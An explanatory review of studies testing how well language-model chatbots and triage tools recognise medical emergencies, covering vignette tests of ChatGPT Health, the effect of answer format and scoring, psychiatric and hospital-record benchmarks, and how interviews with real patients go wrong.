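A smaller first stage could protect patients from an unsafe tool. Each patient would both answer the tool's questions and speak to an adviser, whose decision alone would determine their care. Where the tool's and adviser's decisions differed, later hospital records would show which was right. In a similar Dutch study, 126 people used an app and were then triaged by a nurse over the phone; the two assessments matched 81% of the time. However, the first interview prepares patients for the second. Someone whom the tool has just asked about pain spreading to the arm may mention it to the adviser unprompted, so half of the patients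 should speak to the adviser first.

If the tool then missed no more emergencies in the full trial than the advisers did, and led to needless visits at a similar rate, holding it to a stricter standard would be hard to justify.

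## How often language models miss emergencies and what the tests measure

No trial of that kind appears to exist for a language model. Researchers have instead tested these models on vignettes, old hospital records and messages that patients had posted online. Published rates of missed emergencies range from zero to 77%. Some models are better than others, but the rates also depend on which emergencies the researchers picked, how they let the model answer and how they scored conditional advice.

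### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues report the test behind the claim that ChatGPT Health under-triages more than half of emergencies. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added results such as vital signs and blood tests. Starting two days after the product's launch, they gave the chatbot each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses.

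The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The prompt told it to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians set the right answers from clinical guidelines and agreed closely. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the rest, which included suspected appendicitis. The main figures come from the vignettes with a single right answer.

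| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the most and least urgent ones. It over-triaged 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home when they reported only symptoms, compared with 34% when they also had test results. Few people at home have test results, so the 95% figure is more relevant to first contact.

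The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned this small number, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed with symptoms only |
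|---|---:|---:|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Across all six conditions the missed-emergency rate would be 17%, and a different choice of conditions would have changed it again. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often real users get bad advice, because the researchers did not choose the conditions to match how common they are. Most of the 16 variants barely changed the chatbot's answers, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. One reviewer objected that the model therefore "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

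The asthma failure is still worrying. The patient is 36, has wheezed for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, low oxygen, weak breathing and slightly raised carbon dioxide suggest that the lungs may soon fail. ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs but advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises obvious emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. That conclusion fits the asthma cases better than the ketoacidosis ones, where the chatbot got every symptoms-only response right and went wrong only when it was also given some reassuring test results.

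### Reassuring relatives and missing crisis banners

The study also became known for an odds ratio of 11.7, which measures how much more often the chatbot changed its advice when friends or family played the symptoms down. The advice differed from the chatbot's baseline answer in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. (The odds ratio is larger than this fourfold difference suggests because it comes from a statistical model that compares each vignette with itself.)

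The effect appeared only in vignettes with two acceptable answers. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, which would be unlikely if the chatbot were simply following the relatives' remarks. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level. In the more serious vignettes with one right answer, the under-triage rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The study therefore shows that irrelevant remarks can change the chatbot's answers in borderline cases, but it does not show that they made it miss emergencies. It found no significant effect of race or gender, but with so few misses it could not rule out a large one.

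The results on suicide are more troubling. ChatGPT Health is meant to show a banner with the number of a US crisis line when a user may be at risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

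The banner appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had a suicide method in mind, 24% when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% when the thoughts were passive. A single scenario produced all the banners in the 24% group. "Erratic" describes this pattern better than "inverted relative to clinical risk", the senior author's phrase in Mount Sinai's announcement. An erratic safeguard is still a problem because nobody can predict when it will fail. The triage advice was better than the banners. Among the psychiatric responses with one right answer, only 1 of 64 recommended too low a level of care.

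### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, but the study allowed only one message and one answer. OpenAI also told Pulse that it continually updates the model.

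Ramaswamy and colleagues think any bias in their test favours the chatbot. Their vignettes were complete and well organised, so they expect it to do no better with the partial accounts that patients give. They also point out that OpenAI's health benchmark tests whether models refer emergencies, so the company can hardly treat emergencies as outside the product's purpose.

Either side could be right, because vague patients make triage harder and good follow-up questions make it easier. The study allowed neither, so it cannot show which effect is larger. The researchers told their reviewers that they had not tried any other wording of the prompt.

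### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried other wordings. They gave the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

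They used four formats. The first was the original prompt, and the second kept its wording but removed the instructions about how to answer. For the other two, they rewrote each case as a message a patient might send, with the same facts. The models replied in their own words in one of these and with a single letter in the other.

| What the model received | How it answered | Missed on the four emergency vignettes | Correct on all 60 vignettes |
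|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original prompt | Letter with explanation | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, no answer instructions | Own words | 35% | 81% |
| Patient-style message | Own words | 50% | 79% |
| Patient-style message | Letter only | 21% | 84% |

Changing the format tripled the missed-emergency rate but hardly affected overall accuracy, since only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies. With the original prompt, all the misses came from the symptoms-only asthma vignette. The models sent the patients with ketoacidosis to the emergency department every time.

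Requiring a letter can also cause misses, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found in an earlier experiment with their own asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it when picking a letter but always did when answering freely, while two Claude models got all 25 runs right in both formats. Because the effect varies, no fixed adjustment for format can correct a published rate.

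Format does not explain all the missed emergencies, because systems given the same prompts performed differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the original symptoms-only asthma prompt, and it recommended emergency care every time. ChatGPT Health had recommended it for only one of the 16. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may be the reason. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put the same 960 prompts, with the same answer letters, to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources. It missed 12.5% of the emergencies, a quarter as many as ChatGPT Health. All the misses came from prompts that gave only symptoms, and reassuring remarks did not affect its advice.

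### Advice with a condition attached

The high rate for free-text answers comes largely from how the researchers assigned letters to them. In reply to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, the models typically said the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them.

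Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored every reply, including their own. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any contingency plans, so they scored only the advice to "be seen today". The scale has no letter for "today" between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and they often chose the latter, which counts as a missed emergency.

But a patient with ketoacidosis who follows this advice will either get high readings or be unable to take them, and should go to the emergency department in both cases. The advice counts as a miss even though following it would get the patient to the right place. The asthma replies are harder to defend because they recommended going to an urgent care clinic or an emergency department within hours, and a patient who chose the clinic might lose time there before someone called an ambulance.

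Conditional advice also relies on the patient to remember it and apply it correctly. A sick, frightened patient may remember "be seen today" and forget the rest, or may misread a meter. About 60% of the free-text replies made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test ended before anyone could answer.

The right answers are also open to dispute. One co-author, a physician who did not know how the scoring models had rated the replies, judged 20 of 23 sampled replies safe and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. That is one opinion against that of three physicians working from guidelines. But if those three had accepted two letters as correct for asthma, as they did for appendicitis, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses would not have counted as misses.

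Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show why the rate changed between formats. They asked the models again in each format instead of rescoring the same advice, so the models may have recommended something different, or the scoring may have treated similar recommendations differently. Only the free-text replies went through the scoring models, and the letter-only format did not allow the explanation that the original prompt required. An earlier version of the paper attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability". The new title uses "not only", which is the most the evidence supports.

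To separate the two explanations, the researchers could add one question after each free-text reply, asking the same model in the same conversation which letter its advice amounted to. For the ketoacidosis reply, an answer of D would mean that the miss arose in the scoring, while C would mean that the model had rated the case as one that could wait.

### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger test found far fewer misses. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes and a similar four-level scale. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. When the researchers counted only cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the rate was 8.1%. (Three of the eight authors work for Microsoft, which makes a health chatbot.)

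The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 wrong answers and in 96% of their answers overall, so a service could not use their confidence to decide which cases a clinician should check. ChatGPT Health's confidence was similarly unhelpful, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

As in the asthma cases, the explanations for the misses treated the absence of one familiar danger sign as a sign of lower urgency. The chatbots often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent.

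The chatbots missed few emergencies but often over-triaged, which accounted for 97% of their errors. They recommended unnecessarily urgent care for 54% of the patients who needed only self-care or routine follow-up, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. Some of this may be easy to fix, because the chatbots ranked cases by urgency fairly well but put the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. When the researchers converted each chatbot's answers with a fixed rule, accuracy rose and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. But the researchers checked the rule on reworded versions of the same cases, so it may not work on new ones.

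Here, the chatbots did not miss more emergencies when they answered in free text. They recognised 96% when they gave a one-sentence recommendation, compared with 94% when they answered with a letter. One sentence may have left too little room for the conditional plans that caused errors in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The patients' messages were also longer and clearer than most people would write in a crisis. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 15 chatbots tested, wrote them to include every relevant fact, and half were longer than 564 words.

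### Misses by one level

In both the ChatGPT Health study and the psychiatric test, every missed emergency was rated exactly one level too low. Misses by one level are so common in tests of language models that some ways of measuring safety don't show them at all.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fevers, based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. For each patient, the model had to choose between treatment at the centre, referral to hospital today and immediate referral. All three models scored 100% on the researchers' earlier safety score, which counted either kind of referral as safe in an emergency. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is cheap to run, chose "today" for 77 of the 100 patients who needed immediate referral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Llama 3.3 70B chose immediate referral for all 100.

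Of the patients who needed a same-day referral, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent 85% to hospital immediately, which could overwhelm a hospital with few beds. The vignettes included vital signs and malaria test results, so they tested the kind of triage a health worker does with the patient in the room. Both authors work for the company whose platform supplied the records.

Emergencies are harder to recognise in real messages. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used 300 questions that people had sent to an online medical service, including 26 that the researchers judged to be emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much simpler program that counts words and phrases each recognised 17 of the 26. The language model placed all nine of its missed emergencies one urgency level too low, while the simpler program placed seven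 of its nine at least two levels too low. The sample is small, and two researchers, not clinicians, decided the right answers.

| Test | Who decided | Emergencies missed | Missed by two or more levels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT Health study | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 | 0 |
| Patient-style messages, free-text answers | Six models | 24 of 48 | 0 |
| Psychiatric vignettes | 15 chatbots | 23 of 415 | 0 |
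| Nigerian vignettes | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 of 100 | 0 |
| Nigerian vignettes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Online messages | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 26 | 0 |
| Online messages | Word-counting program | 9 of 26 | 7 |

Language models rarely tell people with emergencies to stay at home, but under-triage by one level is also dangerous. On most of these scales, it means telling someone with an emergency to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. If Martin is having a heart attack, that advice could kill him, just as advice to take an antacid could, yet it would not count as severe under-triage. A developer who reports only severe under-triage could therefore truthfully publish a rate of zero for a tool that misses most emergencies. A safety case should report the rates of both one-level and severe under-triage, and state how many hours' delay each level allows.

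### Ten thousand hospital records

Hospital records allow much larger tests. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation method called SAFE-Triage and uses it to compare two tools on 10,030 records from an American hospital database. The tools rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that the Californian nurses used. One tool, GPT-5.2 with a set of instructions, under-triaged 13.1% of patients. The other, which the researchers call "rule-augmented", under-triaged 29.8%. Over-triage rates were similar, at 29.5% and 27.4%.

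These results do not show that adding rules to a language model makes it less safe. In the second tool, a statistical model chose the urgency level from a few facts about the patient and a list of yes-or-no symptoms, while the language model did tasks such as wording the questions and writing the summaries. The statistical model also treated any symptom missing from the record as absent, and the woman with the sudden headache would be sent home because of the same mistake. It did worse even though the researchers tested it on the same records they had used to build it, which should have improved its results.

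The second tool was more consistent than GPT-5.2. In a separate test that ran 40 cases 20 times each, it gave each case the same urgency level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer 85% of the time on average. The tool was also wrong more often, though buyers may find its consistency reassuring. Heerschap and colleagues did not test a simpler kind of rule that can raise the urgency when a patient reports a red flag but can never lower it. Such a rule could not add missed emergencies the way this tool did.

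Of the level 1 patients, the most urgent, GPT-5.2 rated 67.1% too low and the other tool 85.1%. GPT-5.2 rated nearly all of the patients it missed as level 2, which is still very urgent. The other tool rated 45.1% of the level 1 patients as level 3 or a less urgent level. Both tools were at a disadvantage because the nurses who set the reference levels could see the patients and their vital signs.

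The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, and only 43 of the 10,030 were at the two least urgent levels, so none of these percentages is a missed-emergency rate for people at home. The study can show how well a tool ranks very sick people, but it provides little evidence on whether the tool would have told them to go to hospital.

### Results for newer models

Published tests lag behind the models, and no triage results appear to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. GPT-5.5 is among the newest models with results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested it with messages that reveal a patient's story bit by bit. With a short added instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases, the lowest rate in the test, but it over-triaged 39.4% of the time. A Gemini Pro model showed the opposite pattern, with 11.2% over-triage and 42.8% under-triage. The two models seem to differ in caution at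 least as much as in medical understanding.

The psychiatric test compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer model recognised more emergencies in two families, fewer in one and the same number in the fourth, which is a reason not to assume that newer models do better, although they may well. Instructions can matter as much as the model. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient, its accuracy on patient-style messages rose from 74% to 90%, though they ran this test only once. A health service therefore needs results for the exact product it plans to use, including its instructions, and needs new results whenever the supplier changes the model or the instructions.

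### A conversation with scripted answers

Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which the patient's answers are written in advance. This experiment would test OpenAI's objection directly.

For each case, clinicians would write an opening message containing only what a patient would probably volunteer, and a list of answers to questions the model might ask. Some answers would be "I don't know". If the model told the patient to check their glucose, the script would supply the reading. A person who did not know which model was being tested would match each question to the nearest scripted answer, so that the same script was used for every model. The conversation would end when the model gave its final advice or reached a fixed number of questions.

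Clinicians should score each reply by where a patient who followed it would end up, and how soon, rather than by its wording. The scale should include "today". To settle the dispute about asthma, clinicians from outside both research teams should set the right answers before seeing any replies. The test would need many more than two kinds of emergency, and enough minor cases to show whether a model sends everyone to hospital. The researchers should run it on ChatGPT Health as well as on the underlying models, and repeat the original one-message test on the same day so that an update could not explain any difference between the results.

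If models that first say "be seen today" send the asthma patient to the emergency department once told that the inhaler is wearing off, OpenAI's objection is largely right and one-message tests exaggerate the danger. If they still advise waiting 24–48 hours after the patient has answered all the relevant questions, Ramaswamy and colleagues are right, and the problem is the models' judgement. The models might also fail to ask those questions. In the free-text replies, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient a question 52% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17% of the time. For a model that seldom asks, a test with one message and one answer may be closer to real use than OpenAI suggests.

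## How interviews with real patients go wrong

Real patients forget things, misjudge what matters and don't always follow advice, whereas a scripted patient gives the right answer whenever the model asks the right question. An interview with a real patient can therefore fail at any point between the first message and the journey to hospital, even if the model would have handled the case correctly with complete information.

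### The same models with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse language models do when members of the public use them. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave them written scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance.

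The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Everyone then chose a disposition and listed the conditions they considered relevant. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios.

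| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

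Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but were worse at naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

These models are old, and newer ones may question people better. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models already named a relevant one 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Participants listed a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one, so much of the loss came after the chatbot had said something useful. More knowledge might have helped with dispositions, which the models got right only 56% of the time even with the full scenario.

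The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an invented illness. Unlike real patients, they had a complete description of the illness to consult, but they felt no pain or fear from it and couldn't check their own bodies for symptoms. The accuracy figures also count over-triage and under-triage together, so they don't show how often emergencies were missed.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57% of the time, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted how real people had done. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong, whereas real people's results varied. Sivanathan and colleagues would accept simulation as a first test only if its scores predicted results with real patients, a condition this simulation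 would have failed.

### The patient leaves out the decisive fact

A 34-year-old asks about an aching calf. She thinks she has pulled a muscle, so she doesn't mention that she flew home from Australia two days ago. The long flight makes a blood clot more likely.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of their conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question. Some people narrowed the conversation by asking things like "Could this be related to stress?" One seems to have withheld information deliberately, to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. Patients may also pass on somebody else's reassurance, which changed some borderline answers in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

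Patients who mention the right symptoms can still get the wrong advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of the same condition, a bleed around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

### The system never asks

In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user wrote, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" GPT-5.5 told the user to lie down and sip water, then listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911. It didn't ask until the end whether the room was spinning and whether the user could walk steadily, although it had no basis for choosing between rest at home and an ambulance without those answers.

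When the right next step was to ask for more information, the 11 models in *CARE-Bench* did so in only 19.0% of their responses, or 33.5% with a short added instruction. Even with the instruction, they recommended non-urgent care 42% of the time instead. The scoring may be a little harsh, because another model had to assign one main action to each response, so advice followed by a question could count as advice. A length limit may also have cut off some responses before the question. However, a dizzy patient may also stop reading before reaching a question that comes after the advice.

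Clinicians also rated questioning as the weakest part of both tools that Heerschap and colleagues compared. On a six-point scale, they gave the sufficiency of GPT-5.2's questions 5.18, the lowest of its 13 ratings, and the sufficiency of the rule-augmented tool's questions 4.08. The simulated patient who answered GPT-5.2 was unusually easy to interview, expressing uncertainty in only 0.8% of replies.

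Longer interviews bring out more facts, but not all of them. In *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), 11 models interviewed simulated emergency department patients built from hospital records. After ten questions, the models had obtained 58% to 68% of the facts the patients could have given, and 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medication. Triage doesn't require a complete history, so some of the missing facts would not have mattered. In the benchmark's reference conversations, ten rounds brought out 66% of all the facts but 86% of those marked as important for triage.

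Missing facts are most dangerous when the tool treats them as reassuring, as it did with the woman who had a sudden headache.

### The system fixes on the first complaint

A man reports back pain. Several messages later he adds that he has gone numb between the legs and can't pass urine, which suggests something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine. He needs to go to hospital immediately, but the tool is still handling his case as a strained back.

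*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models revise their urgency ratings as an interview goes on. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read conversations between a triage nurse and a patient and rated the patient's urgency at five points in each conversation, using the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from existing cases, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

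The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic penalises each wrong rating by the square of its distance from the right one: 1 for one level, 4 for two levels, 9 for three. It then compares the total with the average penalty if the same ratings were dealt out to the patients at random:

kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

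Suppose five patients need levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a tool rates them 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. It is off by one level for three patients, for a total penalty of 3. Assigning the same ratings to the patients at random would give an average penalty of 13, so kappa is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77. A tool that rated everyone at level 3 would have a kappa of zero, because shuffling identical ratings doesn't change the penalty.

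The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete hospital records. They did worse on the conversations, and their scores did not improve significantly when they read beyond the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. Deleting those four turns changed the models' scores throughout the conversation, while deleting a block of later turns made almost no difference.

On 50 of the computer-written conversations, the researchers let the models and three expert clinicians decide when they had read enough. The clinicians usually waited for the later turns, while most models decided a quarter or half way through the remaining conversation. The best model had a kappa of 0.295, which means it avoided about 30% of the penalty expected by chance. The clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943, avoiding at least 89% of that penalty, although the paper's abstract gives their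 highest score as 0.929. Kappa penalizes over-triage and under-triage equally, so the best model's score does not show how many emergencies it missed.

The models could identify important evidence in what patients said later, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could pick out red flags from the later turns, and found more of them in the most urgent cases. As the four open-weight models read more of the conversation, the probability they gave to the correct triage level typically fell, to about half its starting value in the best case and a sixth in the worst. Turning on extended reasoning did not solve the problem.

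The clinicians' scores are unusually high for triage, perhaps because the computer-written conversations made the right level more obvious than real patients would. That would make the models' results harder to excuse. The models also read a nurse's interview instead of conducting their own, so they might do better or worse if they chose the questions.

### The system names the danger but gives a mild disposition

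The older symptom checkers showed that an app can list a heart attack among Martin's possible diagnoses and still tell him to see his GP.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two faults that can produce this advice. The model may fail to recognise the emergency, in which case it needs to become better at diagnosis. Or it may recognise the danger but still recommend waiting, because it gives too little weight to missed emergencies compared with unnecessary referrals. Developers seldom specify those weights, so the model's decisions imply weights that nobody chose. For example, if the app puts the chance of a heart attack at 5% and does not send Martin to hospital, it treats a missed heart attack as less than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Most patients would probably disagree. A developer could correct the second fault by lowering the threshold for referral,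 without improving the model's medical knowledge.

Heerschap and colleagues ran each of their two tools 20 times on each of 12 cases of stroke, heart attack or a clot in the lungs. GPT-5.2 put the right condition first in 165 of 240 runs, compared with 108 for the rule-augmented tool. But GPT-5.2's most common urgency rating was too low in three cases, while the rule-augmented tool's was too low in one. Twelve cases are too few to say which tool is safer.

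A plausible diagnosis can even make the disposition worse. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that models rated young women as less urgent than men with identical neurological symptoms. They tended to attribute the women's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a form of raised pressure around the brain. For men, they suggested a more general diagnosis of raised pressure and sent them to the emergency department. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is indeed more common in young women, but the symptoms needed urgent assessment whatever the cause.

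### The system is confident when it is wrong

A chatbot can persuade people by sounding confident. One participant in the British experiment explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". If a chatbot tells a woman whose jaw has ached since she climbed the stairs that it is almost certainly a dental problem, she may stop worrying about her heart.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models become less confident when they make dangerous triage mistakes, which would let a service use low confidence as a signal to bring in a clinician. They gave 11 models the same completed triage conversations and asked for an urgency level and a probability for each of the five levels. They counted a mistake as severe under-triage if the model rated a patient at level 4 or 5 when the hospital had recorded level 1 or 2. Most models that made enough of these mistakes to compare were at least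 as confident when they made them as when they were right.

Only GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 became less confident. This is encouraging, but a service could not yet rely on it. The finding covers only severe under-triage, while most of the emergencies that language models have missed in tests were rated one level too low. GPT-5.6 rated 37% of patients as less urgent than the hospital had, and Claude Fable 5 did so for 41%. Nobody has shown that a confidence threshold would catch most of those errors without sending a large share of all patients to a clinician.

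A service would also have to ask whether the model has sufficiently ruled out the dangerous alternatives to the most likely diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that this is what matters in triage, not how confident the model is in that diagnosis.

### The patient misreads or ignores the advice

A chatbot tells a man with pain in his side that he may have a pulled muscle, a kidney stone or a clot in his lung. He decides it is a pulled muscle and goes to bed.

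The chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions on them were relevant, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Some advice was impossible to follow. One chatbot recommended ringing part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency line, though all the participants lived in Britain.

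Long answers make this worse, because the patient has to find the instruction among the explanations. *CARE-Bench* cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had only basic health literacy or less. A tool could put one instruction first and then ask patients what they plan to do, which would at least reveal a misunderstanding in time to correct it.

### The patient cannot use the tool

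A father types that his six-month-old has a cold and "isn't himself". The baby can't describe any symptoms, so the father has to judge whether the breathing looks laboured, and he may never have seen laboured breathing.

Little of the evidence covers families like his. Bean and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults through an online panel and wrote each scenario as if the participant were the patient. Heerschap and colleagues used hospital records that include nobody under 18, and did not assess people who cannot communicate in writing because of illness, limited literacy or a language barrier. *CARE-Bench* broke down its results by who was speaking, but several of its subgroups were too small to support firm conclusions.

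A medical emergency can leave a patient unable to use a chatbot. Someone having a stroke may be unable to type or find words, and someone struggling to breathe may give up after two questions. A study that drops unfinished interviews from its results could therefore leave out some of the sickest patients. A safety case should count unfinished interviews as failures and include a plan for reaching these patients, such as having a nurse phone anyone who stops replying.

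### One hundred patients at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports the most complete test of a language model with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text chat with Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

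A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone seemed at immediate risk, if it seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 chats needed stopping.

Two of the patients then missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, researchers used medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. It was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 90% of patients and the first suggestion for 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about the same as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine patients and read their records, and in many cases they had also read AMIE's transcript.

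The study shows that a language model can take a competent history from real patients, and that patients will tolerate it. Most rated the conversations favourably, and their attitudes to AI improved. It does not show that AMIE can triage, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and nobody went on to emergency care from the study. Everyone also had an appointment within days, where a clinician could ask whatever AMIE had left out. (Zero stops in 100 chats is also compatible with a low but real rate of serious harm.)

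Supervision may have hidden some failures. Supervisors spoke up three times without formally stopping a chat. Once, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another time, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A triage tool would have to do both alone. A supervisor could also miss a decisive fact that never came up in the chat.

Some of the failures described above appeared even in this study. Two people had to leave mid-chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had one related to mental health. When AMIE's final diagnosis was wrong, its early guesses had usually been worse than in cases it got right. Further questions did not improve them, but its confidence still rose during the conversation. Hard cases could produce the same pattern,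 so this is only weak evidence that AMIE fixed on its first guess.

The participants were easier to interview than the clinic's usual patients. They had to speak English as their main language, use the clinic's online portal and own a computer, because the supervision system did not work with phones. The study excluded patients known to be pregnant and anyone booked for a mental health problem. About half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Even so, about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. Supervisors also noticed that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists.

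Google does not present the study as proof that AMIE works better than ordinary care. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it had no comparison group, and say that larger controlled studies will follow. The study itself calls for research on untriaged patients before AI makes decisions on its own.

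### A trial of unsupervised interviews

The randomised trial that would compare AI triage with current services could also measure how unsupervised interviews perform if it had a third group. Some patients would use the tool alone, some would use it with a physician watching, as in Boston, and the rest would go to the usual service. Comparing the first two groups would show how much supervision contributes.

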